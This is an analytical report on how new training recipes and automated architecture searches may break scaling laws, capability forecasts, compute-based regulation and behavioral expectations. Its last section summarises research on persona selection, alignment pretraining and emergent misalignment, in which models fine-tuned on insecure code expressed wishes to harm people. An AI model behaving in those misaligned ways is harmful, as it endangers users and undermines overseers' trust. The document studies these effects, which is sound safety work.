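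The shift to reasoning models supports his conclusion better than his rule. A forecaster who expected the change of method to slow progress would have been badly wrong. But the rate didn't stay the same, because the new models started higher on Epoch's index and improved more than twice as fast. The old method hadn't stalled either, since non-reasoning models were still gaining 6 points a year. Neither Epoch's data nor METR's contain a clear case in which the old method stopped working and a new one took over.

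The record is also selective. Laboratories keep using whatever works better, so an index of the best models never includes a paradigm that failed. Successful transitions in the past are therefore weak evidence about whether the next attempt will succeed. A fair test would count every time a method stalled and measure how long a replacement took to arrive. Alexander's list of landmarks has a gap of 43 years between the multi-layer perceptron of 1967 and modern deep learning. He could answer that the field now has far more researchers and computers, which is true, but his argument would then rest on present resources rather than on a historical pattern of trends outlasting methods.

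A trend can also stay steady while the laws behind it change greatly. The index measures progress per year, so it reflects spending as well as methods. Khatri and colleagues report that OpenAI increased its RL compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3, and that DeepSeek used only 3.75% as much compute for the RL training of R1-Zero as for pretraining. Two tenfold increases from that level would make RL use more compute than the original pretraining run, so RL compute cannot keep growing this way for long and remain a small fraction of pretraining compute.

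People chose all of these transitions and had years to study them. The transformer appeared in 2017, the Kaplan law in 2020, the Chinchilla law in 2022, and a detailed explanation of why the two laws disagree in 2024. Reinforcement learning moved faster. Khatri and colleagues published what they describe as the first large-scale systematic study of its kind 13 months after the first reasoning models came out, and OpenAI made its tenfold increase in between.

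## Automated recipe search as selection

A recipe search tries many recipes and keeps those with the best scores, whereas most known regularities describe typical recipes. The winner of a large search has an extreme measured score, and it may also be extreme in other properties that correlate with the score.

### The best of many trials

In *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) let language-model agents run 1,773 trials of new architectures. If the scores of 1,773 independent recipes are normally distributed, the best score is about 3.4 standard deviations above the average.

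Whether this winner also breaks a regularity depends on the correlation r between the score and the property that the regularity describes. The winner's expected distance from the average on that property is 3.4r standard deviations. With r = 0.2, the distance is 0.7, and about a quarter of all recipes lie further out in the same direction. With r = 0.8, it is 2.7, and only about 1 in 300 do. A large search is therefore a reason to expect a regularity to fail only if there is also some reason to think that breaking it improves the score.

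Part of the winner's lead is luck, because every measured score includes noise from the random seed and the test questions. If true scores and noise are both normally distributed, then

expected true lead = measured lead × V_true/(V_true + V_noise)

where V_true is the variance of the true scores and V_noise the variance of the noise. With equal variances, half of the lead should vanish on a retest. If the noise has only a third of the standard deviation of the true scores, the retest should preserve 90% of it.

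This formula uses the winner's lead over the average candidate, while papers report its lead over a baseline. Suppose true scores and noise each have a standard deviation of 1 point, and the average candidate is 1 point better than the baseline. The winner's measured score is then about 5.8 points above the baseline, but its expected score on a retest is 3.4 points above it, so the lead shrinks by about 40%.

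Real searches also build on earlier results, so their trials are not independent draws. This helps because a recipe adapted from an earlier one keeps that recipe's real advantages but not its lucky seed. Ning and colleagues measured the benefit on Parameter Golf, a contest to train a small language model within limits on file size and time. After 200 trials, agents that could read the record of earlier trials had lowered the loss by 0.73%, compared with 0.33% for agents that could not.

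### Selection at small scale

Retesting removes luck, but it doesn't help when the test favors the wrong property. Suppose the reducible loss of a standard recipe falls as C^-0.10, where C is compute in multiples of the search budget. One new recipe has a 5% lower loss at every budget. Another has a better exponent, 0.11, but no advantage over the standard recipe at the search budget.

| Compute C | Standard recipe | Lower prefactor | Better exponent |
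| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (search budget) | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.22 |

The recipe with the better exponent takes the lead only at about 170 times the search budget, so a search that ranks recipes by their loss at C = 1 would discard it. Such a search can still keep a recipe with a better exponent if that recipe also has a lower loss at the search budget. The human-designed growing transformers of Chen and colleagues were already ahead at the smallest budgets and would have survived such a test.

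Ranking recipes by their fitted exponents creates a different problem. Suppose researchers measure each recipe's reducible loss at two budgets, a factor of ten apart, with an error of 1% each time. The fitted exponent then has a standard error of

0.01 × √2 / ln(10) = 0.006

If all 1,773 recipes have a true exponent of 0.10, the best fitted exponent will still be about 0.12. The recipe with that exponent probably did worse than usual at the small budget and better than usual at the large one, by chance. Measuring over a thousandfold range cuts the standard error to 0.002 and the best fitted exponent to about 0.107. That is still an apparent improvement of about 7%, more than the 5% that Chen and colleagues report for growth. A search for better exponents needs a second set of runs for its finalists, at new budgets and with new seeds.

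Some systems guard against choosing recipes that scored well by luck. *AIRA_2* (2026) describes a research agent that sets aside 20% of each task's training data, half for scoring during the search and half for validation. This lowers early performance somewhat but gives a more reliable signal. It doesn't remove the bias towards recipes that do well at small scale, because the held-out examples are used to test the same small models.

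### Earlier searches

Zoph and Le's neural architecture search of 2016 let an algorithm choose among options that people had defined. How people defined those options seems to have mattered a great deal, since Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar found in 2019 that random search was competitive with leading methods. AutoML-Zero (2020) instead assembled learning programs from basic mathematical operations. It still rediscovered small neural networks trained by backpropagation, the standard way of computing gradients.

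Other researchers searched for better update rules. Learned optimizers use a small trained network to compute each update, and they tend to work less well on tasks or at scales far from those they were trained on. In 2023, a program search at Google started from AdamW and found Lion, a simpler formula that uses only the sign of an averaged gradient.

### ASI-ARCH and linear attention

Xu and colleagues built ASI-ARCH, a system of agents that searched for better versions of linear attention. Linear attention is a family of replacements for softmax attention whose compute grows in proportion to the length of the text instead of its square. The search started from a design called DeltaNet. One agent proposed a change and wrote the code, a second trained the model, and a third analyzed the result to inform later proposals. The score gave equal weight to training loss, benchmark accuracy and a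 language model's rating of novelty, efficiency and other qualities.

The selection had three stages:

1. The system trained every proposal at 20 million parameters on 1 billion tokens. Of 1,773 proposals, 1,350 beat DeltaNet and passed the other filters.
2. It retrained about 150 of these at 340 million parameters, again on 1 billion tokens. Xu and colleagues count 105 of them as state of the art at this size.
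3. It trained the five most promising at 1.3 billion parameters on 15 billion tokens.

The paper lists losses at both of the smaller sizes for 100 of the designs, so readers can check how well the small-scale results carried over. Gated DeltaNet, in the following table, is a stronger, human-designed version of DeltaNet.

| | Loss at 20 million parameters | Loss at 340 million parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
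| DeltaNet | 4.575 | 3.506 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 4.568 | 3.477 |
| Average of the 100 designs | 4.404 | 3.427 |

The average advantage of the new designs over DeltaNet fell from 0.171 at 20 million parameters to 0.079 at the larger size, while Gated DeltaNet's advantage rose from 0.007 to 0.029. At 20 million parameters, Gated DeltaNet was worse than all 100 new designs and barely better than DeltaNet, so a search that ranked models by loss at that size would probably have discarded it.

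Luck probably explains only a small part of the shrinking advantage. Of the 100 designs, 99 had a smaller lead over Gated DeltaNet at the larger size, and most proposals had already beaten DeltaNet, so selection did not have to pick out rare lucky runs. A more likely explanation is that the changes help small models more than large ones. However, the smaller models were trained on 50 tokens per parameter and the larger ones on only 3, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of model size.

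The gains of individual designs carried over only partly to the larger size. Across the 100 designs, the correlation between improvements at 20 million and 340 million parameters was about 0.5 for loss and about zero for benchmark accuracy. HyenaMAFR, for example, had the largest accuracy gain over Gated DeltaNet at 20 million parameters, 4.1 points, but its gain at 340 million was 1.3 points, close to the average. The small models answered only 500 questions per benchmark, which made their scores noisy. All 100 designs had also passed two rounds of selection, which tends to reduce correlations among the survivors.

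At 1.3 billion parameters, the best design beat DeltaNet by an average of 0.97 points over 14 accuracy tests, compared with 0.34 for Mamba2, an established alternative. The five finalists' average lead over DeltaNet was 0.77 points on the benchmarks used during the search and 0.29 on six new ones. The best design's lead fell from 1.52 points to 0.25. Selection may explain these drops, since designs chosen for high scores tend to score lower when retested. However, Mamba2, which the search did not select, also fell from 0.71 points above DeltaNet to 0.13 below it, so the differences between these architectures may simply be smaller on the new benchmarks. The new benchmarks are also imprecise. One has only 120 questions, so a single answer changes the six-test average by 0.14 points.

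The paper also gives one peak learning rate, 0.0003, for DeltaNet and the new designs, so some designs may have won because they suited that rate and not because they were better architectures. Poor tuning of DeltaNet at the first-stage model size would help explain the 76% success rate at that stage. In a later comparison with the same stated model size and amount of data, Xu and colleagues report a loss of 4.386 for DeltaNet instead of the original 4.575, a difference larger than the average gain of the new designs.

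ASI-ARCH found designs that probably improve on DeltaNet under the settings it tested. It did not measure scaling exponents, and its results at two model sizes don't suggest that the new designs have better exponents.

### A claim of faster scaling

Pepe, Lin and colleagues (2026) claim better scaling in *Agentic Discovery of Neural Architectures*. Their AIRA-Compose system gave 11 agents 24 hours to combine known building blocks into new architectures. The agents tested candidates with millions of parameters, and the researchers extrapolated the best designs to 350 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. This produced 14 architectures, some made only of transformer components and others that also use Mamba layers. The paper reports that one of them, AIRAformer-C, scales 54% faster than Meta's Llama 3.2.

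If this means the exponent is 54% higher, the improvement would be larger than that from replacing LSTMs with modern transformers, which raised the compute exponent by 39% in the experiments of Gundlach and colleagues. The compute multiplier would grow 12-fold with every hundredfold increase in compute.

A scaling exponent 54% larger than Llama's would lower loss substantially at larger sizes. Suppose that loss falls with compute at an exponent of 0.05 for Llama and 0.077 for the new design, and that the two losses are equal at 10 million parameters. If data grows in proportion to model size, the new design's loss would be 22% lower at 1 billion parameters. Pepe and colleagues report an accuracy gain of 2.4% at that size, for a sister design called AIRAformer-D. Loss and accuracy are different quantities, but such a small gain makes it doubtful that the difference in exponents holds over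 the whole range. The 54% may describe a slope over a shorter range or another measure of efficiency.

The range from 350 million to 3 billion parameters would be too short to settle the matter, because it covers at most a 73-fold increase in compute if data grows with model size. A scaling law with three constants (a prefactor, an exponent and a loss floor) can usually fit three model sizes exactly, which leaves no measurement to test it. AIRAformer-C is also one of 14 candidates. Even if all 14 had the same true exponent, the steepest fitted slope would on average be 1.7 standard errors too high.

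The paper's other comparisons suggest that Composer, an earlier search system, did not favor designs that scale well. AIRAformer-C scales 71% faster than Composer's best transformer and 54% faster than Llama 3.2. If both percentages refer to the same quantity, Composer's transformer scales about 10% more slowly than Llama. By the same calculation, Composer's best hybrid with Mamba layers scales about 10% more slowly than Nemotron-2, Nvidia's human-designed model. This would be expected if Composer chose models that did well at small sizes.

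Pepe and colleagues also asked 20 agents to write new attention mechanisms and training scripts. On two tests with long texts, the new mechanisms fell 2.3% and 2.6% short of the best human designs. But on a task that rewards any improvement to a training script within a fixed time, an agent beat the best published result.

### Architecture search compared with tuning

Agents allowed to change any part of a training recipe often improve it just by tuning hyperparameters. To separate the effect of tuning from that of architecture changes, Wijaya (2026), in *What an Autonomous Agent Discovers About Molecular Transformer Design*, ran 3,106 experiments with models of about 8.6 million parameters. One agent could change architecture and hyperparameters, and another only hyperparameters. In each run, the agent had about 100 five-minute trials. The models trained on English text, protein sequences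 or SMILES, a notation for writing molecules as strings of characters.

| Loss in bits per byte | English | SMILES |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting recipe | 1.153 | 0.596 |
| Best after changing hyperparameters only | 1.147 | 0.581 |
| Best after changing architecture as well | 1.123 | 0.586 |

On English, architecture changes accounted for 81% of the improvement. On SMILES, the agent that could change the architecture did worse than the one restricted to hyperparameters. The difference in final loss was not statistically significant (p = 0.246), but the restricted agent made significantly faster progress. Wijaya concludes that the starting architecture was already close to the best for such simple data, so trials spent on changing it were wasted. On proteins, all the methods ended within 0.3% of each other.

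Much of the gain on English may have come from trying many architectures and keeping the best, whoever proposed them. Wijaya also tested random architectures with the default hyperparameters, and the agent's progress on English was not significantly better than theirs, so the result does not show that agents are good at designing architectures. With only three to five runs per method, though, the comparison could have missed a moderate difference.

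The short trials imperfectly predicted the results of longer training. When Wijaya trained 20 architectures on SMILES for both five minutes and two hours, the rank correlation between the results was 0.54. If results are normally distributed with this correlation, the winner of 100 short trials, at 2.5 standard deviations above the average, would be only about 1.4 above it after two hours. Because the estimate comes from just 20 architectures, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8.

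Wijaya also reports that the best architectures differed by type of data, yet all 41 changes the agents discovered also worked on the other types. On this account, the differences arose from what each agent happened to try first. That would suggest that findings can transfer between recipes, but the test was lenient. A change passed if it raised the loss by less than 1% on the new data, and on proteins the entire gain from the search was below 0.3%, so a change could lose all its benefit and still pass.

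### Recombination of known techniques

The winning designs give little evidence that searches produce unfamiliar recipes. Xu and colleagues had a language model classify the source of each idea in their 1,773 architectures. In the 105 winners, 48.6% of the ideas came from published papers, 44.8% came from the system's own earlier experiments, and 6.6% were original, compared with 10.4% in the other architectures. The winners mostly used gates and convolutions and rarely included exotic components such as mechanisms inspired by physics.

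The winners thus had extreme scores but more conventional designs than the losers, even though the judge rewarded novelty among other qualities. In the earlier formula, the correlation between novelty and score was probably negative, in which case harder selection would make winners more ordinary. The classification is only a rough guide, because an experiment can lead to a new idea and a language model may fail to recognize an old one.

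The agents of Ning and colleagues also relied on known techniques. Of their 1,197 trials, 157 came from agents responsible for architecture. Only 45 of the 1,197 improved on the best recipe so far. The gains were 38.7% on a benchmark score for a small language model, 4.59% in training time for an image classifier, and 0.81% in loss on Parameter Golf. Much of the largest gain came from engineering. One agent replaced slow attention code with a faster version, and later agents used the time saved to train on more tokens.

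On Parameter Golf, public contributions had lowered the loss from 1.2244 to 1.0810 before the search began. The agents lowered it to 1.0722, adding about 6% to the earlier improvement. Ning and colleagues also cite MLGym-Bench, a set of research tasks on which agents' gains often came from better hyperparameters rather than new algorithms or architectures.

A recipe made of familiar techniques can still break a regularity. Adding a gate to softmax attention nearly eliminates attention sinks, and changing where the optimizer applies weight decay can prevent neural collapse. A recipe's originality is therefore a poor measure of how far it is outside the range where a particular regularity holds.

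### What could lead to unfamiliar recipes

More compute would have little effect if developers used it only to run more trials. For independent draws from a normal distribution, raising the best result from 3.4 to 4.4 standard deviations above the mean takes about 60 times as many trials. The Parameter Golf search also had diminishing returns, with 90% of its gain coming from the first 200 of 900 trials.

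Testing recipes on larger models would make more difference. By the usual formula for training compute, the 1,773 first-stage trials in ASI-ARCH together used less than twice the compute of one final 1.3-billion-parameter run. Running every trial at the size and data of those final runs would take about 2 × 10^23 operations, roughly a third of the compute that trained Chinchilla. A large laboratory could afford that. Recipes that do badly at small scale but improve well with scale would then be more likely to survive, and these may include designs that look unpromising by current standards.

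The search space is often narrower than it appears. Agents in ASI-ARCH could write arbitrary code for a layer, but they had to keep the model's width, its number of attention heads and the layer's connections to the rest of the network. The system stopped any model that trained at less than half the baseline's speed. It also discarded any model whose loss was more than 10% below the baseline, assuming that future tokens had leaked. The loss check is a sensible precaution, but it would also reject a real improvement of that size.

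Another 2026 paper, *Agentic Neural Architecture Search*, proposes that a language model design an architecture and divide it into slots, each with interchangeable modules. A conventional search then chooses a module for each slot. This way, people don't have to define the options for each new task, but the search stays close to the first design. Wider search spaces also produce more failures. When Xu and colleagues gave a general-purpose program search the same language model and 120 attempts, 8.3% of the attempts produced a valid architecture, compared with 37.4% for ASI-ARCH.

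Better agents might matter most, because the usual search procedure makes large changes difficult. In Wijaya's experiments, the agent made one change at a time and kept it only if the loss improved after five minutes of training. A new kind of architecture may need new hyperparameters and several changes that help only in combination, and this procedure would reject each change tried alone. A stronger agent could make all the changes in one trial or keep working on a promising design after poor early results. Most of the ASI-ARCH proposals came from o3 and GPT-4.1, models from 2025, so their low originality is weak evidence of what newer agents would propose with larger budgets and fewer restrictions.

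## Capability forecasts under unfamiliar recipes

Forecasts of future AI capabilities often start from how much compute developers will have. Predicting a capability from compute takes three steps, each of which relies on a relationship that researchers measured on earlier models.

| Step | Assumption about the new recipe | Changes that could break it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compute to loss | Same exponent and loss floor as the old recipe, or a known compute multiplier | A better exponent |
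| Loss to benchmark score | Equal loss means equal scores | Different training data |
| Benchmark score to real-world capability | Equal scores mean equal usefulness | Choosing recipes by their benchmark scores |

The first two steps can work well when researchers fit them to the recipe they want to forecast. Chen and colleagues used small growing transformers to predict that their 7.4-billion-parameter model would score 0.384 on a set of benchmarks, and it scored 0.387.

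### The size of the error

A forecaster who measures a new recipe's compute multiplier at small scale and assumes that it stays constant may underestimate the recipe's advantage at larger scales. Chen and colleagues' growing transformers have a multiplier of 1.6 at 10^20 FLOPs and a projected 2.7 at 10^25, an average increase of 11% with every tenfold increase in compute ((2.7/1.6)^(1/5) = 1.11).

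Gundlach and colleagues measured exponents of 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for transformers, which give a factor of 10^(0.093/0.067 − 1) = 2.4 instead. The last row of the following table uses an estimate they cite that the compute budgets of notable models grow 4.1-fold a year.

| | Growing transformers | LSTMs to transformers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rise in the multiplier per tenfold increase in compute | 1.11 times | 2.4 times |
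| Underestimate after five tenfold increases | 1.7 times | 87 times |
| Actual reducible loss compared with the forecast | 6% lower | 26% lower |
| Years of compute growth that the error represents | 0.4 | 3.2 |

Few capability forecasts are precise enough for an error of 0.4 years to matter, but an error of three years would make most of them useless. A forecaster who didn't know about the new recipe would do even worse and miss the entire multiplier, which Gundlach and colleagues put at 77 for 2017 budgets and 352 for 2023 budgets. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Ho and colleagues, had summarized the transformer's advantage as a single multiplier of 7.2 (95% interval 3.3 to 45.7).

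Small gains could also compound into a large one. Seven successive improvements of 5% would raise an exponent by 41%, slightly more than the step from LSTMs to transformers did. It is unclear whether an automated search could combine that many. The boundary operator and growth improved the exponent independently in Chen and colleagues' experiments. But the compute savings that Gundlach and colleagues measured did not multiply when combined, so exponent gains may not fully compound either.

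Forecasts can also be too high. Gundlach and colleagues point out that many forecasts assume that algorithms improve at a steady yearly rate at every level of compute. If most of the improvement appears only at larger compute budgets, a shortage of chips or energy would also slow algorithmic progress below the assumed rate.

### From loss to scores and capabilities

The second step is unreliable even for familiar recipes. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from a study by Gadre and colleagues. On a predictable task, the score y depends on the loss x as

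y = a·exp(cx) + b

where a, b and c are fitted constants. Only 18 of the tasks (39%) followed this formula closely. On the others, scores fell as models improved, changed direction, jumped suddenly, varied too much from model to model or showed no trend.

Changing the training data makes this step harder because losses on different training sets are not comparable. Researchers have to measure every model's loss on the same text, and the choice of text can change the conclusion. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, models trained on the web collections C4 and RedPajama followed the same curve when loss was measured on C4. When loss was measured on computer code, the models trained on C4 seemed much better. On another task, switching between the two texts reversed which training set looked better.

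Some of the irregularity probably comes from how researchers measure. Lourie, Hu and Cho compare ten tasks shared by two studies and show three whose trends differed. One of these, BoolQ, had no visible trend in one study only because that study's models covered too narrow a range of losses. Also, the 39% figure counts fits to a single formula, and a task whose scores jump may follow a different one.

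Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, had more success with an S-shaped curve. They did not use loss at all. Instead they collected the scores of 77 base models from 21 families on standard benchmarks and found that three combinations of these scores explained about 97% of the variation. The first, a kind of general capability, explained nearly 80%. Written for a single capability S, their law for a model from family f with training compute C is

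S = θ_f log C + ν_f

error on a new task = σ(βS + α)

where σ is the S-shaped logistic function. The constants θ_f and ν_f belong to the family, while α and β are the same for every family. The recipe therefore matters only in the first equation. A recipe with a higher ν_f has a constant compute multiplier, and one with a higher θ_f has a multiplier that grows with scale.

Using only models weaker than Llama-2 7B, this method predicted several abilities that had seemed to emerge suddenly. It also predicted GPT-4's performance on agent tasks using only models weaker than GPT-3.5. Some of the model families had trained on synthetic text or mostly on code, so this is good evidence that the link between general capability and specific tasks holds across large changes in training data. It is weaker evidence about architecture, which varied much less. The method also does not predict θ_f for a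 new recipe, so someone must first train models of several sizes and test them.

The third step is the hardest to check, since real-world usefulness has no agreed measure. Agent benchmarks and METR's time horizons come closer to measuring it than multiple-choice questions do. When automated search selects recipes by benchmark score, it can also inflate their scores, as may have happened with the ASI-ARCH finalists.

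### Rules that use training compute

Some laws treat training compute directly as a sign of capability. The EU AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which include those whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models (Paul, Weiss, *EU Commission publishes guidelines on general purpose AI obligations*). The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOPs in total (European Commission, *Article 51*).

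A better recipe could keep a model below that threshold. With a multiplier of 2.7, a growing transformer would need only 3.7 × 10^24 FLOPs to match the loss of a standard transformer trained with 10^25. With a multiplier of 352, a new recipe would need 2.8 × 10^22, which is less than the 10^23 FLOPs that, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, help identify general-purpose models.

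The Act has several ways to correct for this. Article 52, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, lets the Commission designate a model as a systemic risk on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. A provider above the threshold can also try to show that its model poses no such risk. The Commission's 2025 guidelines count smaller variants of large models as general-purpose models if the originals were, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). That covers one way to get capabilities with little compute, but it doesn't address better recipes for training from scratch.

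Article 51 also requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect better algorithms or hardware, and the European Commission's *Recital 111* calls the threshold "initial". Whether to raise or lower it is less clear. Better algorithms let developers reach a given capability with less compute, which is a reason to lower it. But the legal test compares a model with the most advanced ones, and as those improve, a model just above 10^25 FLOPs may no longer be among them, which is a reason to raise it. In April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026) reported for the news service MLex that tens of models would probably exceed the threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed to an update although experts and EU governments had urged one.

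The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models are in force. Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force* notes that the July 2026 amendments postponed many duties for high-risk systems but not those for general-purpose models. The Commission has been able to fine providers of these models since 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, sets a threshold of 10^26 operations and includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in the total. From 2027, a state agency must recommend updates to the definition every year, but only the legislature can change it. Neither law counts the compute models use to answer questions. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate by Ho and Berg that the shift to reasoning models was equivalent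 to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, but required much more compute per answer.

Developers have tried to account for better algorithms by using effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the recipe's compute multiplier. In its Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024, Anthropic made a fourfold increase in effective compute one of the triggers for a new full assessment. OpenAI called for evaluations at every twofold increase in its first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023. Both companies have since revised these policies.

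Effective compute is well defined only if the recipes have the same exponent. Otherwise it depends on the compute scale at which developers measure the multiplier. Suppose a developer switches from standard to growing transformers and doubles its training compute to 10^25 FLOPs. With the multiplier of 1.6 measured at 10^20 FLOPs, effective compute rises 3.2-fold, which is below a trigger set at a fourfold increase. With the projected multiplier of 2.7, it rises 5.4-fold, which is above the trigger. The result also depends on the reference recipe. A developer who keeps using the same modern transformer reaches the trigger after a fourfold increase in compute if that transformer is the reference, but after a 2.7-fold increase if the reference is an LSTM.

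### Refitting the laws for each recipe

Researchers can fit new scaling laws for a new recipe instead of relying on old ones, and AI systems are making part of that work much easier. In *Can Language Models Discover Scaling Laws?*, Lin, Ye and colleagues (2026) collected over 5,000 training experiments from published studies and turned them into seven tasks. In each, an agent has to find a formula that predicts the results of larger experiments from those of smaller ones. Existing agents did poorly, but the researchers' own system, SLDAgent, extrapolated more accurately than the human-made laws on all seven tasks.

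*Scaling Law Discovery (SLD)*, by Lin and Ye, describes SLDAgent, which usually starts from a power law and a standard fitting routine. It then repeatedly rewrites the code for both, runs the new versions and keeps the best ones while maintaining some variety. The fitting routine matters because a good formula is of little use if its constants are hard to estimate.

SLDAgent can also extract more information from each experiment. An earlier study, Step Law, ran about 3,000 experiments to find good learning rates and batch sizes, but fitted its rule to only the 17 best settings. SLDAgent found a formula for the loss as a function of model size, amount of data, learning rate and batch size, then calculated which settings minimize the loss.

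However, SLDAgent works from finished experiments and trains no models itself, so a new recipe still needs a ladder of training runs. Each of Chen and colleagues' ladders took roughly 2 × 10^20 FLOPs, if the budgets were evenly spaced on a log scale between 10^18 and 10^20. Tuning each architecture separately took additional compute. This tuning was needed partly because the best amount of data differed, at 5 tokens per parameter for the standard transformer and 7 to 8 for the growing ones.

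A large laboratory could easily afford this ladder, which takes only about 1/50,000 of the compute of a 10^25-FLOP run. But the ladder ends five orders of magnitude below the run it should predict, and a better formula can't make up for missing data on the loss floor. Extending the ladder to 10^23 FLOPs would shorten the extrapolation to a factor of 100 and take about 2% of the final run's compute.

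Refitting is also less useful when the data change, because loss is then no longer a reliable guide to capability, as Lourie and colleagues warn in their 2026 work on small models. Researchers would also have to refit the link from loss to scores, which is less reliable than the fit for loss.

Outsiders can't build a ladder for a recipe that the developer keeps secret. Ruan and colleagues' method partly avoids this problem, since it works with proprietary models whose training compute is unknown. But it requires testing a finished model, so it can't provide a warning before training.

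Finally, results under the new recipe may not follow the expected kind of formula. When Lin and Ye tried in 2023 to predict how well pretrained models would do after fine-tuning, a Chinchilla-style law fitted badly because the power law began only after an initial phase with a different shape. They spent a great deal of research time finding a revised formula, which had the same number of constants and cut the average error from 0.036 to 0.007. SLDAgent later found a formula for the same problem automatically, but it had data from experiments that people had already run. If a ladder stopped before the second phase began, an agent would have no sign that the curve was about to change.

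## Behavioral expectations under unfamiliar recipes

Scaling laws can predict how well a model will score, but not whether it will deceive its users or reveal its plans in its reasoning. Expectations about such behavior are mostly generalizations from existing chat models, and each depends on particular parts of the training recipe.

| Expectation | Parts of the recipe it depends on | Changes that could undermine it |
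| --- | --- | --- |
| Models behave like human characters | Pretraining on human text | Far more reinforcement learning after pretraining |
| Training on narrow bad behavior causes broad misbehavior | Fine-tuning that finds the broad solution more easily than the narrow one | A different inductive bias, shorter training |
| Written reasoning reveals what a model is doing | Long computations that have to pass through text, and graders that do not see the reasoning | More computation between words, rewards for reasoning that looks good |

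### Human-like personas

A network that predicts human text has to model the people who write it and the characters they invent. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that post-training, which turns the network into a chat assistant, mainly selects and refines one such character. This would explain why a Claude model running a vending business told a customer that it was wearing a navy blue blazer. When the researchers began a Claude model's reasoning with a phrase about its secret goal, the model completed it with a goal of making paperclips. That is a stock goal in stories about dangerous AI, and it is hard to see how post-training could have rewarded that answer.

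If personas come from the training text, different text should produce different behavior. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this by pretraining four 6.9-billion-parameter models on about 550 billion tokens each, varying only the material about AI. Each model was then given thousands of scenarios with one aligned and one misaligned option. Only some of these scenarios had served as templates for the documents added to the training data.

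| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, template scenarios | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| About 1% added text on misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| About 1% added text on well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

All four models then went through the same post-training. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behavior, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned option 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on text about well-behaved AI. But the model trained on text about misaligned AI now did better than the one trained on ordinary text, so post-training can change how pretrained models rank.

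The effect of the well-behaved examples is large and extends to scenarios the added documents did not cover. The small rise from 45% to 51% is less certain, because Tice and colleagues trained only one model on each mixture. The experiment also measured choices between two written options, which is different from acting. Still, it supports the persona account, since changing the characters in the data changed the assistant's choices.

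The persona work does not test a recipe in which pretraining matters less. In a summary of that work, Anthropic raises the concern that longer and more intensive post-training will make AI systems less persona-like, and notes that post-training already grew substantially in 2025. If reinforcement learning comes to use more compute than pretraining, expectations about AI behavior based on human characters will need new evidence.

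### From narrow training to broad misbehavior

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security flaws, and its replies in unrelated conversations began to express a wish to harm people, an effect they called emergent misalignment. On the persona account, writing insecure code is evidence of a malicious or careless character, so the training strengthens that character in general. Marks and colleagues point out that the broad effect disappears if the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code. The same code then no longer implies bad intentions.

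Emergent misalignment occurs under more than one training algorithm. Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, also found it after reinforcement learning on reasoning models. But it depends on the model. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and compared each with a copy fine-tuned on secure code. Only two models became significantly more misaligned in both runs, and three more did in one of the two runs.

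Schreiber and Goldstein found a consistent effect in only two models, both mixtures of experts, with 235 and 671 billion parameters. Across all their models, the effect grew with size (a correlation of 0.67). *Emergent Misalignment in Mixture-of-Experts Models* instead reports less misalignment in sparser models, which use a smaller share of their parameters for each token. That comparison covers only three models, all much smaller than Schreiber and Goldstein's two. The models in both studies also differ in training data and post-training, so neither result isolates the effect of architecture.

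Training length has a clearer effect. Schreiber and Goldstein saved checkpoints during fine-tuning and found that models learned most of the coding task before they became misaligned. In five of the seven runs with emergent misalignment, stopping early preserved at least 90% of the task performance without a significant difference from the control, though a small difference could have gone undetected. With GPT-4o, reducing the learning rate to 3% of its original value removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

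Changing the learning-rate schedule alone does not seem to improve behavior. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice with several schedules. None gave clearly better behavior at the same or lower training loss. Misalignment usually grew as the loss fell, so the learning rate may matter mainly because it determines how much the model learns from the bad examples. This is compatible with the gap that Schreiber and Goldstein found, because training loss can keep falling after a model has nearly mastered the task.

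Some reported effects come from superficial features of the data. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment but found it highly sensitive to such features. Earlier work had suggested that a little good training quickly reverses the misalignment, but most of that rapid recovery disappeared when Rao and colleagues controlled for response length.

We can't predict from these comparisons what a new optimizer would do. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Soligo and colleagues in which general misalignment was easier for a model to learn than misalignment confined to one subject. If this explains why misalignment generalizes, then the effect depends on inductive bias, and an optimizer with a weaker bias toward shared rules might produce narrower misbehavior. Dragutinović and colleagues found that models trained with Muon failed to learn shared rules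 that models trained with SGD learned, but only tested this in very small models. A useful test would be to fine-tune the same language model with Adam and with Muon to equal loss on the bad examples, then repeat the comparison on a model pretrained with Muon, because using different optimizers for pretraining and fine-tuning can itself affect the result.

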